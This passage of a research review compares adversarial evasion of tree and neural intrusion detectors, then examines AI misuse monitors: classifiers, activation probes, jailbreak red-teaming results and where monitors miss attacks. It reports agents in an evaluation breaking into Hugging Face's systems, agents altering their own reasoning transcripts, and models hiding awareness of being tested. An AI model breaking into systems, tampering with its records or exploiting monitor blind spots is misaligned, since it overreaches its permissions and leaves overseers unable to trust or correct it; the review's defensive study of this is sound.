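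However, 0.3 is 30 times Raj and colleagues' smallest budget, so these results don't show that a forest without identifiers would fail at 0.01. The identifier explanation remains plausible for that one experiment. A quick test, which wouldn't require retraining, would be to restore the original identifiers in the altered flows that fooled the forest and classify those flows again. If accuracy recovered, that would show that changes to the identifiers caused the collapse.

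### Gradient masking

A model can look robust because the attack was weak. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines gradient masking as a defence making a model's gradients less useful to an attacker, whether on purpose or by accident. The gradients may be missing, wrong, randomly varying, or too small or too large to use. Decision trees lack useful gradients even without a defence. In either case, attacks that follow gradients fail, though other attacks may still succeed.

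The same paper lists signs that a model's gradients are not masked. Attacks that use gradients should do better than attacks that don't, and running an attack for more steps should make it more successful. XGBoost fails both tests in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. ZOO, which uses estimated gradients, left XGBoost's index on phishing websites at 0.98, almost the same as its ordinary accuracy, and running ZOO for ten times as many steps made no difference. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that make the model more wrong, lowered the index to 0.36.

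XGBoost's index on UNSW-NB15, a network traffic dataset, was 0.89 under ZOO and 0.30 under Square Attack. The gap between the two attacks averaged 53 to 58 points across four datasets and five random seeds. An experimenter who used only ZOO would have concluded that XGBoost was very robust.

Masking is hard to rule out by trying more attacks because the right one may not have been found yet, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out. An exact search avoids this problem because it proves whether an evasion exists. Zaro's certificates therefore rule out masking as the reason the trees resisted evasion, within the limits on what the attacker could change. Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search also rules it out for the digit experiment.

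Masking is a well-documented source of error, but it also can't explain Raj and colleagues' result, because their attack succeeded despite being badly suited to trees. Masking therefore doesn't explain why their forest and Zaro's gave conflicting results.

A weak attack can also make a neural network look more robust than it is. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* tested its neural network only with FGSM and PGD. By default, PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. Increasing the step size to 0.1 lowered the network's index on UNSW-NB15 from 0.76 to 0.67. This is still far above the random forest's 0.18, but the forest's score comes from Square Attack, which nobody ran on the network.

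### What suitable attacks find

HopSkipJump needs only a model's labels, so it works on trees. It starts from an input that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original input until it reaches the boundary between the two labels. There it tries small random changes, checks whether each one alters the label, and uses the results to choose its next move. A tree's output changes at the boundary, so these tests provide information that a gradient can't.

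In *Evading Botnet Detection*, Geiginger and Zseby (2024) used the HopSkipJump attack against a random forest and a support vector machine. Both models used only features that remain visible in encrypted traffic. On two datasets, altering a few basic features significantly reduced the share of botnet flows that each model caught. They also checked that the altered flows were consistent with traffic statistics and protocol rules and were still valid botnet samples.

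This is better evidence than an unrestricted feature-space attack, and it shows that a forest can be easy to evade even when the attacker changes only a few features. The study didn't include a neural network, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better. The HopSkipJump flows generally didn't fool models other than the one they were made for. The FGSM flows did, but their feature values were far outside the normal range for botnet traffic.

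HopSkipJump can also miss most of the evasions that exist. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, the random forest's index on UNSW-NB15 was 0.84 under HopSkipJump and 0.18 under Square Attack. The study used few queries and tested HopSkipJump on fewer flows, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Transfer attacks are even less predictable. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) argues that attacks designed for smooth models don't transfer reliably to boosted trees. Elizalde and colleagues provide a good test of transfer to a forest. Their neural network and five-tree forest used the same 16 features, computed from a flow's first 16 packets. The attacker tried to make malicious flows look like ordinary web traffic or encrypted DNS.

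With web traffic as the target, PGD fooled the neural network 99.9% of the time at a budget of 0.3, and the altered flows fooled the forest up to about 80% of the time across the budgets tested. With encrypted DNS as the target, PGD fooled the network 92.3% of the time, but the forest only 30% to 35% of the time at best. Elizalde and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the forest is more robust. But they did not attack the forest directly, and an attack designed for one model usually works less well on another.

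None of the altered flows satisfied all the rules that real flows obey. Most often, the numbers of client and server packets no longer added up to 16. Steering PGD towards more realistic combinations of features made it break fewer rules, and reduced its success rate against the neural network to 20.7% for web traffic and 52.5% for encrypted DNS. Allowing unrestricted changes can therefore make neural networks, as well as trees, look weaker than they are.

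### Same features, different networks

Djilani and colleagues avoided many of these problems. They compared two tree ensembles with five neural networks designed for tabular data, using the same features and rules for every model on a given dataset. Their main attack tries PGD first and then a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and combines the most promising candidates. Only the genetic search can be used on the trees. The table shows the percentage of cases in the class of interest, such as phishing sites, that each model still classified correctly.

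| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 27.5 | 48.3 | 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 10.3 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| STG (neural network) | 52.6 | 56.9 | 63.6 |
| VIME (neural network) | 2.8 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| RLN (neural network) | 0.0 | 10.6 | 60.9 |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 5.6 | 8.3 | 46.0 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 0.3 | 9.1 | 5.5 |

Both tree ensembles were more robust than most of the neural networks on credit and phishing, but on intensive care they beat only TabNet. The random forest recognized only 49.3% of the intensive-care cases before the attack. STG was the most robust model on all three datasets. An experiment with STG as its only neural network would have found neural networks more robust than trees, and one with only TabNet would have found the reverse.

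The forest's 27.5% accuracy on credit is also too high. When Djilani and colleagues gave it inputs altered to fool VIME, its accuracy fell to 6.5%, so the direct search had missed most of the evasions. On phishing, the direct search found more evasions than any of the transferred attacks. Experimenters should try both kinds of attack on every model and count the lowest accuracy. By that measure, the forest would still beat four of the five networks on credit.

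Neural networks also vary widely in robustness on network traffic. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested the same five kinds of network on botnet detection, with 756 features and 360 rules that altered flows had to obey. All five were between 95.1% and 97.8% accurate before the attack. Afterwards, STG and TabTransformer scored 95.3% and RLN 94.1%, but VIME fell to 40.8% and TabNet to zero. The study included no trees, but the range is so large that the choice of network could change the winner in almost any comparison with them.

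Simonetto and colleagues also found that, with ordinary training, a network's robustness to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict its robustness to attacks that obeyed them. This supports the idea that restrictions on the attacker can change which model looks best.

Attacks that succeed nearly every time don't help rank models by robustness. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) used an attack that needs only a model's predicted labels. On one dataset, the attack fooled XGBoost 96.4% of the time, a random forest 96.9% and TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, 95.4%.

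### Different inputs, budgets and measures

Different inputs make the Amoeba and NetMasquerade results hard to interpret, but they can't explain why Zaro's results conflict with those of Raj and colleagues, because each of those two experiments gave all its models the same features. It's also unclear which kind of input is safer, since packet sequences did better than summaries in the NetMasquerade study but worse in the PANTS study.

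The measured gap between models depends strongly on the budget. Under PGD, Raj and colleagues' "CNN" led the forest by 58 percentage points at a budget of 0.01 and by less than one point at 0.1. Under SimBA, Zaro's forest led the 1D-CNN by 9 points at 0.2 and by 81 points at 0.5. But the same model led at both budgets in each experiment, so the choice of budget within an experiment doesn't explain why different models led in the two experiments.

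The scale could matter more. If a few extreme flows had inflated a rate's standard deviation to 100,000, Raj and colleagues' smallest budget would let the attacker raise that rate from 10 packets per second to 1,010. Zaro's largest budget would let an attacker raise a typical feature from 10 to only about 54. But Zaro's budget would usually allow the larger change for packet sizes, which have a limited range, so neither attacker is stronger for every feature. The scale may have contributed to the forest's collapse on ACI-IoT-2023.

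The two experiments also measured success differently. Raj and colleagues counted every wrong label, including a harmless flow labeled as an attack, which no intruder would want. Zaro counted only missed attacks, at a 1% false-positive rate. The low alarm threshold may have helped Zaro's forest, but neither study tested its forest at both kinds of threshold.

### An experiment to settle the question

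An experiment to settle the disagreement would train a random forest, XGBoost and several neural networks on the same features of the same flows. Zaro's corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 would be a good starting point, because the code is public and includes the exact search. The networks should include STG and larger versions of the two Zaro used.

The experimenter would then attack the same trained models twice, once changing any of the 82 features and once changing only those an attacker controls. Any difference in the results would come from which features the attack could change.

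An exact search would find the smallest change that evades each tree ensemble. The experimenter would attack the neural networks with PGD, Square Attack and SimBA, running PGD from many starting points with steps large enough to use the whole budget. They would also try the flows that had fooled the other models. For each flow, they would record the smallest change that evaded the network in any of these attacks.

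These methods would give a firmer answer if the trees were more robust, because only the trees' results would be exact. If the networks seemed more robust, the result would be provisional until someone verified the networks too. Flood and colleagues have already proved small intrusion-detection networks robust in some regions, so verifying the smaller models may be possible.

If the trees led only when the attacker was restricted, the main reason for Zaro's result would be that the attacker couldn't change some of the features. If the trees led in both conditions, they would have some other advantage on this data. If one of the new networks beat the trees in both conditions, Zaro's networks were probably poor examples. The current evidence suggests the first outcome, in which the trees lose much or all of their lead once the attacker can change the victim's replies.

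The experimenter could test most of the remaining explanations without retraining the models, by repeating the attacks at a threshold of one half and with budgets in ordinary standard deviations. Testing the effect of the identifiers would need a second set of models that also used flow IDs, ports and timestamps.

The exact search may be slower when all the features can change, because the solver has more combinations to rule out. If it leaves any flows undecided, the results should give a range, as Zaro's do. The list of the attacker's own features would also need to correct the problems with Zaro's list of 42, which, for example, omits the initial window and treats averages over both directions as freely adjustable.

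## What AI monitors read and what an attacker can change

Zaro's attacker could alter 42 of the 82 numbers that described a flow. The AI monitors that developers have described in most detail instead take text or a language model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text). Nearly all of this input depends on what the attacker writes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published tests of their own monitors in January 2026. These monitors were language models, small classifiers on activations, or combinations of the two, and none used decision trees.

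### Classifiers that read prompts and responses

Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers that look for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers have to withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the response as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

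Cunningham and colleagues compared their own implementation of the two-classifier design with three newer systems:

- An exchange classifier reads the prompt, then checks each new piece of the response together with the prompt.
- A two-stage cascade runs a cheap exchange classifier on everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one.
- The production system is also a cascade, but its first stage is an activation probe.

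Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table gives the amount of computation relative to the two-classifier design.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
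|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the first two systems were equally robust and discoveries were independent, the red-teamers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The production system also refused more traffic than the other cascade, which may explain some of its lead.

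The results also depend on who is attacking. Experts outside the bounty program found jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that worked on all the questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has since met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined.

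These monitors raise alarms far less often than the intrusion detectors in Zaro's experiment. Zaro's detectors flagged 1% of harmless flows, while Anthropic's production system refused 0.05% of exchanges, and some of those refusals were probably correct.

An average over all traffic can hide a heavy burden on one group of users, though. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around harmful requests. A wider margin makes misses less likely but also blocks more harmless requests. The company gave Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, a wider margin than earlier models. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5 and sent them to a less capable model, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

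### Probes on a model's activations

The simplest activation probe is a logistic unit like the one in the padding example, but with far more inputs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe that uses every layer has 188,416 inputs per token.

The probe adds very little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

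A probe that watches a response as it appears has to judge it before the end, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm for that paragraph towards one half. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token its own weight in the loss:

wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ/τ)

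Here zₜ is the score at token t before the sigmoid, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is a setting fixed at 1. If three positions in a harmful exchange score −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can then classify the first two as harmless with almost no penalty.

Attacks succeeded against the best probe about 1.4% of the time on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

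*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed Google DeepMind's deployment of such probes in Gemini. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only those for the prompt. Most were trained only on short prompts, but some test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

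The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts flagged and attacks missed. The mean probe averages a score over all tokens. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, while the rolling probe does this within windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result. The maximum probe here has 20 scoring units and adds up each unit's highest score. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the request.

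| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Automated red-teaming missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 |
| Maximum probe | 1.1 | 6.0 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Rolling probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
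| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling probe for further experiments. It handled long prompts well but missed over 40% of the attacks that another language model had reworded. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds using a weighted error that counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, so each probe has its own false-positive rate. Harmless security questions triggered far more alarms than ordinary coding prompts, so a single false-positive rate would be a poor guide to how well these monitors work for security professionals.

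Reading activations is not always better than reading text. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compared four monitors on four families of jailbreak, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Depending on the family, one open classifier that reads text missed 64% to 90% of harmful responses, another missed 39% to 88%, and an activation probe missed 33% to 86%. The probe did much better than both text classifiers on one family, but slightly worse than both on another.

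The fourth monitor uses activation watermarking. The developer fine-tunes the language model so that its activations point in a secret direction whenever its response is harmful, then checks for that direction. The monitor missed 34% to 68%. A network operator has no comparable option, because it can't retrain an attacker's machine to send packets that are easier to recognize.

These miss rates are far higher than Anthropic's 1.4%, but they can't be compared directly. The two studies used different attacks and different protected models, and Anthropic's probe covered a narrower subject.

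### Language models as monitors

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of these five monitors on automated red-teaming, but running it on every prompt costs more than 10,000 times as much as running a probe. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested cascades, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to the language model. One cascade had a lower average error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in the error rates was large.

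A model can also assess its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then generates an assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

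At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much harm both missed. Since June 2026, though, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

Other monitors watch AI agents working inside the company that developed them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say these monitors are now the main oversight of such agents, and ask whether a monitor runs everywhere that agents work before asking how accurate it is.

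In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitor of written reasoning on those agents. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's estimate, not a detection rate from a test.

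### The cost of a partial view

In the NetGuise study, a longer observation window made a traffic classifier harder to evade. Anthropic's exchange classifier also suggests that more context helps. It reads each response together with the prompt, and some responses can't be understood without it. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was less than half that of the two separate classifiers. But the exchange classifier was also larger than the old response classifier, which could explain some of the gain.

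The Gemini probes never read the response, so they can act before the model writes anything. However, they can't use evidence that appears only in its answer. Kramár and colleagues describe probes on responses as future work.

Reading more text doesn't always help, though. The mean probe read every long prompt in full and missed 99.1% of the long attacks, because an average over so many tokens hardly reflects one short passage. The maximum probe missed none, but flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts, probably because a longer text gives it more chances to find a high-scoring token. An architecture that works on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones.

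Training on long prompts also cut an attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling probe got most of this benefit without long training examples by combining its scores differently.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues for checking activations after the response has begun. In November 2026, Mitra acknowledged that the experiments no longer support this because of errors in the evaluation code. The remaining argument is theoretical. If a defence compares activations with a harmless reference, it can't detect an attack whose activations match that reference. This is nearly true by definition, and it gives no estimate of how much a monitor gains by waiting for the response to begin.

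### Could decision trees monitor AI systems?

None of the monitors that Cunningham, Kramár, Aremu and their colleagues compared is a tree ensemble, so these studies have no results to compare with those for Zaro's random forest. A developer could train a tree ensemble on activations, but there are reasons to expect it to suit them poorly.

A decision tree tests one activation at a time, but information about harm often lies in a combination of many. Suppose an exchange is harmful whenever a + b exceeds 1, where a and b are two activations. A linear probe can learn this rule exactly with two weights and a constant. A tree has to approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase of separate tests on a and b. With thousands of activations, a forest would need a great many tests to approximate the single weighted sum that a linear probe computes.

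Trees also need a fixed number of inputs, but a prompt produces one set of activations per token. The developer would first have to reduce these sets to a list of fixed length, for example by averaging them. The Gemini results show that this step can matter as much as the classifier.

Agent logs are a more natural use for trees. A developer could count the commands an agent ran, the files it changed, the machines it contacted and the bytes it sent, which would produce a table much like a flow record. If the agent uses a network, some of the table's columns could come from an ordinary traffic classifier. The traffic results would then be more relevant, although no experiment discussed here has tested trees on agent logs.

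### Numeric budgets and rewording

In experiments on traffic classifiers, researchers can state exactly what the attacker may do, for example by letting each feature change by up to 0.2 on a fixed scale. Text has no natural equivalent of this limit. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. A limit on the number of changed words therefore allows some edits that alter the meaning and excludes many that preserve it.

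An attacker's altered request must keep its purpose and still get a useful answer. No simple formula can test this, so Cunningham and colleagues used language models to grade the answers against lists of required details. Grading errors therefore affect the measured robustness.

Disguising a request may make a language model worse at answering it, which can limit how much disguise an attacker uses, just as added bandwidth and delay do on a network. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of them correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two published attack methods. The difference between the two attacks shows that the loss of accuracy depends on the method, and a future method might reduce accuracy much less.

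An attacker who can freely choose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible strings. Checking them all at a billion a second would take more than 10⁸³ years. Most of the strings are nonsense, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, 10⁵⁰ would remain.

A large number of combinations doesn't by itself rule out an exact answer. The boosted trees in the digit experiment had up to 10¹²⁰⁴ combinations of leaves, and the solver still found the smallest change. It could discard large groups of combinations at once because the trees consist of simple thresholds and the limits on the attacker are linear inequalities. A language model that reads text has no short list of thresholds, and the requirement that the text still make the same request is not an inequality that a solver can use.

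Learned representations also make it harder to identify features that an attacker can't change. Zaro could list the features of the victim's replies and hold them fixed. In most language models, each activation can depend on all the text up to that point, so no activation after the attacker's first word can be assumed to be out of the attacker's reach. The attacker can't change the activations for the developer's instructions, which come before the user's text, but these are the same for every user with those instructions and so contain no information about the attack.

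### What a certificate on activations would cover

The exact search used on traffic classifiers would also work on a tree ensemble that takes activations. It could prove that the ensemble flags every list of activations within ε of a given one. In symbols, if h holds the activations and f is the monitor, the certificate states that

f(h′) = "harmful" for every h′ with |h′ᵢ − hᵢ| ≤ ε in every position i

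This describes a box around h. A developer wants a different guarantee. If φ(t) stands for the activations that a text t produces, the monitor should satisfy

f(φ(t′)) = "harmful" for every text t′ that makes the same request as t

The first statement implies the second only if every such text produces activations inside the box. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a rewording changes one activation by 0.8. The certificate is still correct, but it doesn't cover that rewording.

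The box is also too large, because most combinations of values within its limits probably don't correspond to any text. A search might therefore find an evasion that nobody could write. This is the same problem as an altered flow record that no packets could produce, but it is harder to address. A traffic experimenter can at least write down many of the rules that connect packets to features, whereas the connection between text and activations is computed by the entire language model.

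A box large enough to hold every rewording would probably not solve the problem. It might also contain the activations of harmless prompts, and a monitor that flagged everything in the box would raise false alarms on those prompts.

A tree ensemble has no special advantage here, since a linear probe is much easier to certify. The lowest score that a linear probe can give anywhere in the box is

w·h + b − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

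where w holds the weights and b is the constant. If the original score is 3.2, the absolute weights add up to 40 and ε is 0.05, the lowest score is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. This is above zero, so a probe with its threshold at zero flags the whole box. The calculation takes one sum instead of a solver, but the result has the same limitation as the certificate for trees.

Developers could estimate how serious the limitation is by collecting many rewordings of each request and checking how many fall inside the certified box. The certificate would mean little in practice if many fell outside. Finding them all inside would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that untested rewordings also fall inside.

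Randomized smoothing could guarantee that a monitor's verdict stays the same when an attacker inserts or changes a limited number of tokens in the text itself. The monitor would classify many copies of the text, each with random tokens deleted, and take a vote, much as CertTA does with packets. The guarantee may not cover a rewording that replaces nearly every token, because the copies of the original and the reworded text could then have nothing in common.

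### Evidence that the monitored party cannot write

Records that the monitored party can't write might help an AI monitor, as the victim's replies may have helped Zaro's tree ensembles. This is an inference from the traffic results, and none of the studies of AI monitors discussed here tested it.

What an attacker can change depends on whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. A person misusing a chatbot writes the prompt, and the model writes the response. An AI agent that may be a threat writes its own reasoning, messages and commands. The table gives a rough comparison for agents.

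| Evidence | Where it comes from | How the agent can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The agent | Chooses every word |
| Commands | The agent | Chooses them, but they still have to do the job |
| Activations | The agent's own computation | Indirectly, through what it reads and writes |
| Replies from other systems | The environment | Chooses the requests that lead to them |
| Logs on a separate machine | The environment | Causes the events, but can't edit the entries |

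After the Hugging Face incident, investigators relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. Henry quotes a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. If a classifier had been trained on those transcripts, the agents it monitored could have edited its inputs.

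A genuine transcript may also leave out important reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey argues that this makes the need for monitors that inspect activations more urgent.

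Such monitors can give more than a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn activations into a written description and another to reconstruct the activations from it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used this method to find cases where Claude's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

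Activations are harder for an agent to edit than a transcript, but the model under suspicion still produces them, so they aren't equivalent to the server's replies in a traffic dataset. The same concern applies to self-assessment. Asking a model to assess itself makes sense when the threat is a human user, but if the model itself is the threat, the assessment comes from the party being monitored.

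The closest parallel to the server's replies is a log that another machine creates and stores. It might record which programs ran, which files changed and which addresses the agent contacted. The agent still influences the entries through its actions, just as an attacker might get longer replies from a server by sending different requests. But if the agent can't alter or switch off the logging system, it can't log an action as something else.

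Such logs would be less useful against misuse of a chatbot. If the harm consists of dangerous instructions in a response, there may be no outside event to record until long after the conversation. Even for agents, a log shows what happened but not always why. Two agents might delete the same files, one because a user asked it to clean up and the other to hide its mistakes, and the log entries would look identical.

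## What attackers know about traffic classifiers and about AI monitors

To evade a classifier, an attacker has to find out which changes to the input will fool it. The traffic experiments make very different assumptions about how the attacker does this. Zaro's black-box attacker sees the detector's exact score after every query, while NetMasquerade's attacker learns only whether a probe got through. Some security researchers doubt that real intruders can learn even that. How an attacker learns about an AI monitor depends on whether the attacker is a chatbot user or the monitored model itself.

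### Five kinds of power over a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues describe an intruder who already controls at least one machine inside a network and wants to stay undetected. They divide the intruder's power over the detector into five parts and judge how realistic each one is:

- **Training data.** An intruder who can read it can build a similar detector, and one who can add to it can corrupt the real one. Both are unlikely, because the data sits on a well-protected machine or with an outside vendor. If the detector retrains on live traffic, the intruder's own traffic might end up in the training data, but the intruder can't check whether it did.
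- **Feature set.** Intruders probably can't get the full list. They can guess much of it, since detectors tend to use similar features.
- **Detection model.** Knowing the trained model is very unlikely. An intruder who could modify it wouldn't need to evade it.
- **Feedback.** This is the power to send traffic and learn the detector's verdict, which Apruzzese and colleagues call an oracle.
- **Depth of manipulation.** Intruders can change their traffic. They can edit the features directly only if they have taken over the software that computes them.

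It is hard for an intruder to find out whether a detector flagged their traffic, because the alerts go to an administrator. Each query also puts more suspicious traffic on the network, so a careful intruder sends only a few, perhaps spread over days or weeks. If the detector blocks traffic automatically, the intruder can check what arrives. The intruder may also get into the detector's logs, or buy the same commercial product and test it in private.

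Apruzzese and colleagues consider attacks most realistic when the intruder changes real packets, knows some of the classifier's features, and has no feedback or training data. One experiment they reviewed fits this description and cut a detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. In another, a learned agent evaded a botnet detector almost 80% of the time after only dozens of queries. They consider this attack less feasible because it needs feedback, though a few dozen queries probably wouldn't prompt an investigation.

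Google's phishing detector gave attackers unlimited feedback because it was built into the Chrome browser. Anyone could make a web page, visit it and see whether the browser raised a warning. Researchers used this to work out the type of model and its most important features, then lowered a phishing page's score from 0.99 to 0.45. This would have been much harder if the classifier had run on a remote server, as intrusion detectors usually do.

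### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, go further. They argue that the constraints on changing real packets are hard to satisfy, and that the intruder must also know which features matter. They also doubt that feedback would make sophisticated attacks worthwhile. Someone with enough access to see the detector's output could simply try things until one worked.

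They find three approaches that might work in practice. An attacker can add random padding without knowing anything about the detector, but the padding may make the attack easier to detect. An attacker can infer the detector's behavior from response times or dropped packets, but these also vary with network load, and collecting them takes long enough for an administrator to notice. An attacker can also train a surrogate model on similar traffic, but the surrogate attack they reviewed assumes access to half the target's training data, and its altered flows may not fool the real detector.

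elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that regular retraining makes an attacker's knowledge go out of date. They tested this on three detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Each day, they retrained the detectors on a mix of new and earlier traffic, without any altered flows. The attacker had full access to the first day's model and used its gradients on all three days. The table shows the detectors' accuracy under PGD.

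| Detector | No attack | Same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Old gradients evidently lose much of their value within a day, but the security benefit is hard to judge from these figures because the researchers altered harmless flows as well as attacks, and accuracy counts errors on both. On the first day the convolutional network caught 92% of the attacks, so most of its errors were false alarms, which an intruder would not want to cause. The fully connected network missed half of the attacks on the first day and still missed 14% after two retrainings. The support vector machine recovered completely, which is surprising. It is a linear model, so its gradient depends only on its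 weights, and retraining would have had to change them drastically.

The experiment also tested only gradient-based attacks and included no decision trees. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to do little against random padding, which doesn't use a gradient. An attacker who could keep getting the detector's verdicts could also retrain their own model whenever the detector was retrained.

### Attacks with little or no feedback

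NetMasquerade, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, partly answers the claim that evasion is impractical, because it only requires that the detector block the traffic it flags. But it uses 1,000 to 2,000 probes, far more than the few dozen queries that Apruzzese and colleagues thought would go unnoticed. Amoeba may need several times as many probes as NetMasquerade.

An attack can also work without verdicts from the target. In *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) trained small agents to disguise flows before sending them to a detector that wasn't used in the agents' training. The attacker first trains a surrogate detector on traffic recorded from the target network, or on existing recordings of a similar one. The attacker then trains a reinforcement-learning agent against the surrogate and installs it on a hacked device, where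 it needs about half a megabyte of memory and six milliseconds per flow.

The detectors used nine features, including the ports, the TCP flags and the size of the victim's replies. The agent could raise only three of them: the bytes it sent, by up to 100 kilobytes; the packets it sent, by up to 100; and the flow's duration, by up to 100 seconds. Domico and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on four datasets. The table shows their published success rates, averaged over the datasets.

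| Detector | Attacker knows model and network | Knows network only | Knows model only | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73% | 34% | 22% | 21% |
| Fully connected network | 73% | 49% | 28% | 32% |
| Random forest | 46% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| XGBoost | 20% | 13% | 13% | 10% |

With no knowledge of the model or the network, the agents still succeeded about 21% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely. In this condition, they evaded the random forest 64% of the time on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 1% of the time on BoT-IoT, a dataset of attacks on smart devices. An attacker without feedback can't tell which of these situations they are in.

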